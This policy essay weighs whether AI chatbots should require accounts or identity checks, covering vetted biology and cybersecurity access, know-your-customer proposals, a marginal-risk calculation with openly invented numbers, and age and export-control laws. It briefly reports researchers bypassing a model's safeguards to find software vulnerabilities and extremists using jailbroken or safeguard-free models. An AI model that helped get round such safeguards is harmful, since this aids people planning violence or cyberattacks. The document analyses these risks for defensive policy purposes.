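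An identity document is much harder to replace, because a banned user would need someone else's. Anthropic has begun asking for one in a few situations, such as when a user wants certain capabilities. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, the company accepts an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, sometimes with a live selfie. It rejects photocopies, student cards, temporary paper documents and digital licences, so a refugee with only temporary papers would fail. An outside company, Persona, holds the images.

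An identity check would probably deter many people who are planning a crime, but it would also deter people with an embarrassing illness or a story to leak to a journalist. It also can't reveal what someone intends to do. The soldier who blew up the Cybertruck in Las Vegas, for example, could presumably have shown valid identification.

These records are useful only as long as the provider keeps them. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default when developers use its programming interface, and that the standard period on Google's cloud platform is 90 days. Those limits don't apply to ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini conversations. But eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the Tumbler Ridge attack, so a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted well before the attack.

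### Vetted access for biology and cybersecurity

Institutional vetting also checks why someone wants access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show who they are, which organisation they belong to and how their research fits its mission. OpenAI also asks the organisation to name someone to watch for misuse by insiders, and to report any suspected cases to OpenAI within 24 hours. This leaves far more evidence than an account does, and a banned user would need a new employer to regain access. The remaining danger is that the vetting would approve a scientist with a genuine job and bad intentions.

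Paying customers may still need to be vetted. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns that buying a subscription doesn't automatically bring access to the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for access since 11 September 2026. At launch, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's cheaper team plan for scientists requires the company to verify that the applicant leads research at an academic or nonprofit institution, and it still blocks the strongest models from professional biology work. Schemes like these are most likely to leave out independent researchers and people at small companies.

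Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. When someone asks Fable a professional research question in biology, the service passes the question to a less capable model. Anthropic can therefore keep its chatbot open to the public and vet only the people who want the most dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI does something similar for cybersecurity. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would extend to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a model that refuses fewer requests for those in the highest tiers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Individuals need a government identity document and must pass other checks, including one on their device's security.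 Since September they have also needed a physical security key to log in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anyone without one goes back to ordinary access, so the scheme doesn't reduce the general public's access.

The companies also want to see what vetted users do. OpenAI may limit access to its most permissive models for customers whose data it can't inspect, and Anthropic generally requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it keep their data.

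None of this transfers easily to questions about ordinary violence, because most people who ask them have nobody to vouch for them. Explosives are a partial exception, because mining and demolition companies could apply for access on behalf of their staff.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that developers of models capable of serious harm as well as good adopt the "know your customer" checks that banks use against money laundering. It also mentions that when banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day, some customers split their payments into smaller ones. Similarly, a provider that examined each account separately could miss misuse spread across several accounts.

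Other proposals would have companies that rent out computing power check their customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, want the US government to make sure those companies identify their clients. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a stricter version in which cloud companies would log all use under verified identities and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified. Both target people training frontier models. Neither would require someone typing questions into ChatGPT to identify themselves, because that person rents no computing power.

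### The marginal-risk method

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged AI systems on a scale from fully closed to fully open. She treated the choice of who gets access, selected users or the general public, as separate from how a developer delivers the model. For example, a chatbot on a company's own servers can be restricted to a few approved people or open to everyone. Solaiman accepted that people get around such restrictions, such as by sharing passwords, but argued that the restrictions still create a barrier.

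*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives six steps for assessing how much risk a release adds. The paper covers open-weight models, but it also suggests comparing a release with a more restricted version of it, which is the comparison needed here.

| Step | Applied to unregistered use |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Someone planning violence wants a chatbot's help without giving a name |
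| Existing risk | The same person could open a free account, or use a rival chatbot or a search engine |
| Existing defences | Refusals, filters, cookies and network records, ordinary police work |
| Evidence of added risk | Almost none in public, for or against |
| Ease of new defences | High: the provider can tighten filters, offer a weaker model or bring back the login |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | How many people a form would stop, and what they would do instead |

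The biggest difference between a hosted chatbot and an open-weight model is that a provider can easily add new defences to the chatbot. Developers can't take back an open-weight model once they release it, but a provider that drops registration can restore it in an afternoon if the change turns out badly.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against the steps they had set out and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They stressed that the gaps made those studies insufficient to show that open models had added risk, but didn't make them wrong. They also warned against assuming that a restricted service is safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

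Their own ratings were preliminary, and one needs redoing. In early 2024 they rated the added risk from open models that search for software vulnerabilities as low, assuming that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. It isn't an open-weight model, but the rating was made before such models existed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or release method. By that standard, removing a sign-up form calls for a new assessment even if the model stays the same.

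### A worked example

The added harm from unregistered use can be estimated with one multiplication:

added harm = extra attempts × chance of useful help after filtering × share who could not get that help elsewhere

An attempt here means one plotter's whole effort to get help, however many messages it takes. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose 1,000 plotters a year use a chatbot without an account. If the provider introduced a sign-up form, 950 would fill it in and 50 would not. Those 50 are the extra attempts. If 30 percent of them get useful help despite the filters, and 20 percent of those could not have got it elsewhere, then

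50 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 3

so unregistered use helps three people a year who would otherwise have gone without. If there were no alternatives at all, the last factor would be 1 and the result would be 15. With the alternatives back and stricter filters that let only 10 percent through, it would be 1.

The calculation for public release also includes plotters who have accounts. If there are another 4,000 of them, all 5,000 attempts result from public release, and at the same percentages the chatbot helps 300 people a year. The stricter filters would reduce that number to 100, while a sign-up form would reduce it to 297. A provider with limited staff should therefore work on its filters first.

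These results are no more reliable than the guesses behind them. If the number of extra attempts is between 10 and 200, the chance of help between 10 and 60 percent, and the share without alternatives between 5 and 50 percent, the estimate ranges from one person every 20 years to 60 people a year. Nobody has published data that would narrow that range much.

The factors also affect each other. People who give up at a sign-up form are probably the least committed, so they are more likely to stop after a refusal but also less likely to look for another service. If 10 percent of them got help and 60 percent of those would not have looked elsewhere, the answer would again be three. The two changes cancel out only because of the numbers chosen here, and errors in real estimates may not.

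#### Comparing yourself with your rivals

A company can make its own contribution to risk look small by pointing to its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework, under which the added risk from a new release "is likely low" if similar models are available with few safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that this reasoning could lead to each company behaving recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

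The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the cumulative increase in risk a "boiling frog" scenario. Each release adds only a little risk, but that risk becomes part of the baseline for the next release, so the total keeps rising. The report proposes setting a fixed limit on tolerable risk before measuring these increments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies use different baselines, so their claims of low marginal risk are hard to compare.

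Registration has the same problem on a smaller scale. If one chatbot adds a sign-up form, many of the people it stops will use another chatbot without one. If every big provider added a form, the share of people without an alternative might rise from 20 to 60 percent, and each provider's form would then keep nine people from getting help instead of three. A provider may therefore be right that adding a form alone would do almost nothing, even if forms on every service would do more.

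#### When severity outweighs frequency

Counting the people helped gives every kind of help equal weight, however dangerous it is. Suppose the three people helped each year are planning knife attacks, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying out an attack that would not otherwise have happened, killing two people. That is 0.06 expected deaths a year. Now suppose that once in 30 years the chatbot helps someone who wants to start an epidemic, with the same 1 in 100 chance of success and 10,000 deaths if it works. That is 3.3 expected deaths a year. The second kind of help is 90 times rarer but leads to more than 50 times as many expected deaths.

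*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Added risk should therefore be stated in deaths or injuries, rather than as a percentage, wherever anyone can estimate them.

The rare catastrophe dominates the total in such calculations, and nobody knows its probability. If the true chance of success is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll falls to 0.03 deaths a year, half that of the knife attacks. Even so, the argument is good enough to justify vetting people who want advanced help with biology. It supports a general sign-up form much less, since a request for an email address would hardly stop someone patient enough to attempt a biological attack.

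### Where people would go instead

People can use an open-weight model without an account or a provider monitoring them, and they can remove its safeguards. Researchers at a counter-terrorism centre of the US Department of Homeland Security have found that extremists are increasingly turning to models without safeguards, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). The committee gave no figures, so the trend may still involve few people.

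Some people argue that requiring sign-up is pointless because plotters will leave. Others argue that monitored services should stay as easy to use as possible, so that plotters remain where someone might notice them. Both arguments depend on how many people would leave and what a provider can do about those who stay.

The worked example assumed that the alternatives refuse as often as the chatbot does. Suppose instead that everyone who moves to an alternative picks an unmonitored model that gives useful help 80 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent on the monitored service. Suppose also that the provider can identify 1 percent of dangerous visitors who have no account, 4 percent of those with a free account and 10 percent of those who have shown a document.

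| Rule for 1,000 plotters | Stay | Move | Give up | Get useful help | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign-up | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 10 |
| Free account | 950 | 40 | 10 | 317 | 38 |
| Identity document, many move | 400 | 400 | 200 | 440 | 40 |
| Identity document, few move | 400 | 100 | 500 | 200 | 40 |

With these numbers, requiring a free account slightly increases the number of people who get help, because the 40 who move get more of it. But it also nearly quadruples the number the provider can identify, because the people who stay leave a record. The claim that sign-up is pointless overlooks those people and looks wrong, at least if most plotters fill in the form.

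The argument for keeping monitored services easy to use is stronger against requiring identity documents than against requiring a free account. If many people switch to other services, requiring a passport from everyone instead of a free account raises the number of plotters who get help by almost 40 percent and identifies only two more. If most people give up instead, the passport rule cuts the number helped by more than a third. The outcome probably depends on the plotter, because an organised group would switch services, while an impulsive teenager might not know where to go.

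The argument for keeping plotters on a monitored service favours requiring an account that is free and quick to open over dropping registration. Keeping them there is useful only if the provider can work out who they are and then acts on it, and anonymity makes identifying them harder.

A provider could also let people chat anonymously and ask them to log in only if a classifier flags something. Most harmless visitors would never see the request. A dangerous visitor might take it as a warning and leave, and the classifier would wrongly flag some people asking innocent questions about violence.

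### The case for wide access

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether a developer should release a model, because it doesn't account for the benefits of release or what people lose when a developer withholds a model. Those benefits don't depend on whether public use improves the next model.

The most obvious benefit of access without an account is that people get help with debts, symptoms and relationships that they wouldn't discuss with anyone they know. OpenAI keeps a logged-out chat available only for the current session, which is safer for someone who shares a computer with a controlling partner. The company still receives the conversation, but the user may be more worried about their partner seeing it.

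Open access also lets outsiders check what companies claim. GAO's investigators could test four chatbots covertly because the services were open to the public, and so could the campaigners who posed as 13-year-olds. If every user needed approval, the companies would decide who could test their chatbots. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar argument for open-weight models, which allow much deeper inspection than a chat window does.

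Solaiman argues that restricted access concentrates power in a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, whose staff rarely include the people most affected by their systems. OpenAI makes a similar argument for its cybersecurity programme, saying it doesn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI still decides who gets access through the programme, but it uses published criteria that a small organisation can meet as well as a large one.

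The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that no form of age verification is safe, because face scans, identity documents and analysis of people's behaviour all create new risks to privacy and free expression. It also argues that only the biggest companies can afford to check everyone, so a rule meant to restrain those companies could protect them from smaller competitors. The second argument is persuasive as long as checks are expensive, but a shared service that confirmed a user's age without revealing a name would weaken it.

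Most of these benefits remain if users have to sign up for a free account. People can still get help, and researchers can still test the chatbot. Signing up mainly removes the chance to ask questions anonymously, which matters a lot to a small number of people. The case for public release is therefore stronger than the case for unregistered use, but public release also adds more risk.

### Laws that would change who can use a chatbot

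Child-safety laws are the most likely to end unregistered use. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law and signed on 10 September 2026, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A company could keep its chatbot open to anonymous visitors by choosing the second option, but adults without an account would then get the version meant for children. That version might resemble OpenAI's logged-out service at its launch in 2024, which blocked more kinds of content than the version for account holders.

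New York's law, signed in October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors. One of them is flattery, according to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). Operators can remove the restricted features or establish that the user is an adult, although *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) describes the age checks as a requirement. Companies that check must offer several methods, at least one of which doesn't use government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. Deletion is good for privacy, but it also means that a check could put off anonymous visitors without leaving any age data for the police.

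The US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) goes further and would require age checks for AI chatbots. The Record reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill unanimously, and that it would make people prove their age with identification, biometric data or financial data each time they talk to an AI companion. The bill defines a chatbot as any system whose answers its developers haven't fully written in advance, which would include ChatGPT and a shop's customer service assistant. EFF points out that users could no longer just state their age, and expects many companies to block minors instead of building a verification system for routine enquiries. If the checks applied to every chatbot under this definition, unregistered use as it exists now would end in the United States.

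Governments can also restrict access by nationality. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

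The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded with a marginal-risk test. It gave the same tasks to less capable models, many of which found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the comparison was the right one to make. It would have been more useful before the suspension.

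An ordinary account would not have helped, because an email address doesn't reveal nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls for users' nationality. If more such orders follow, a company that can't tell which nationality each user has may have to block all of them, which gives it a strong commercial reason to ask for passports.

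Counter-terrorism legislation has been much more modest. In November 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). The bill wouldn't restrict access. But if the assessments recorded whether each plotter had used a subscription, a free account or no account, they would provide a real figure to replace the made-up number in the calculation above.
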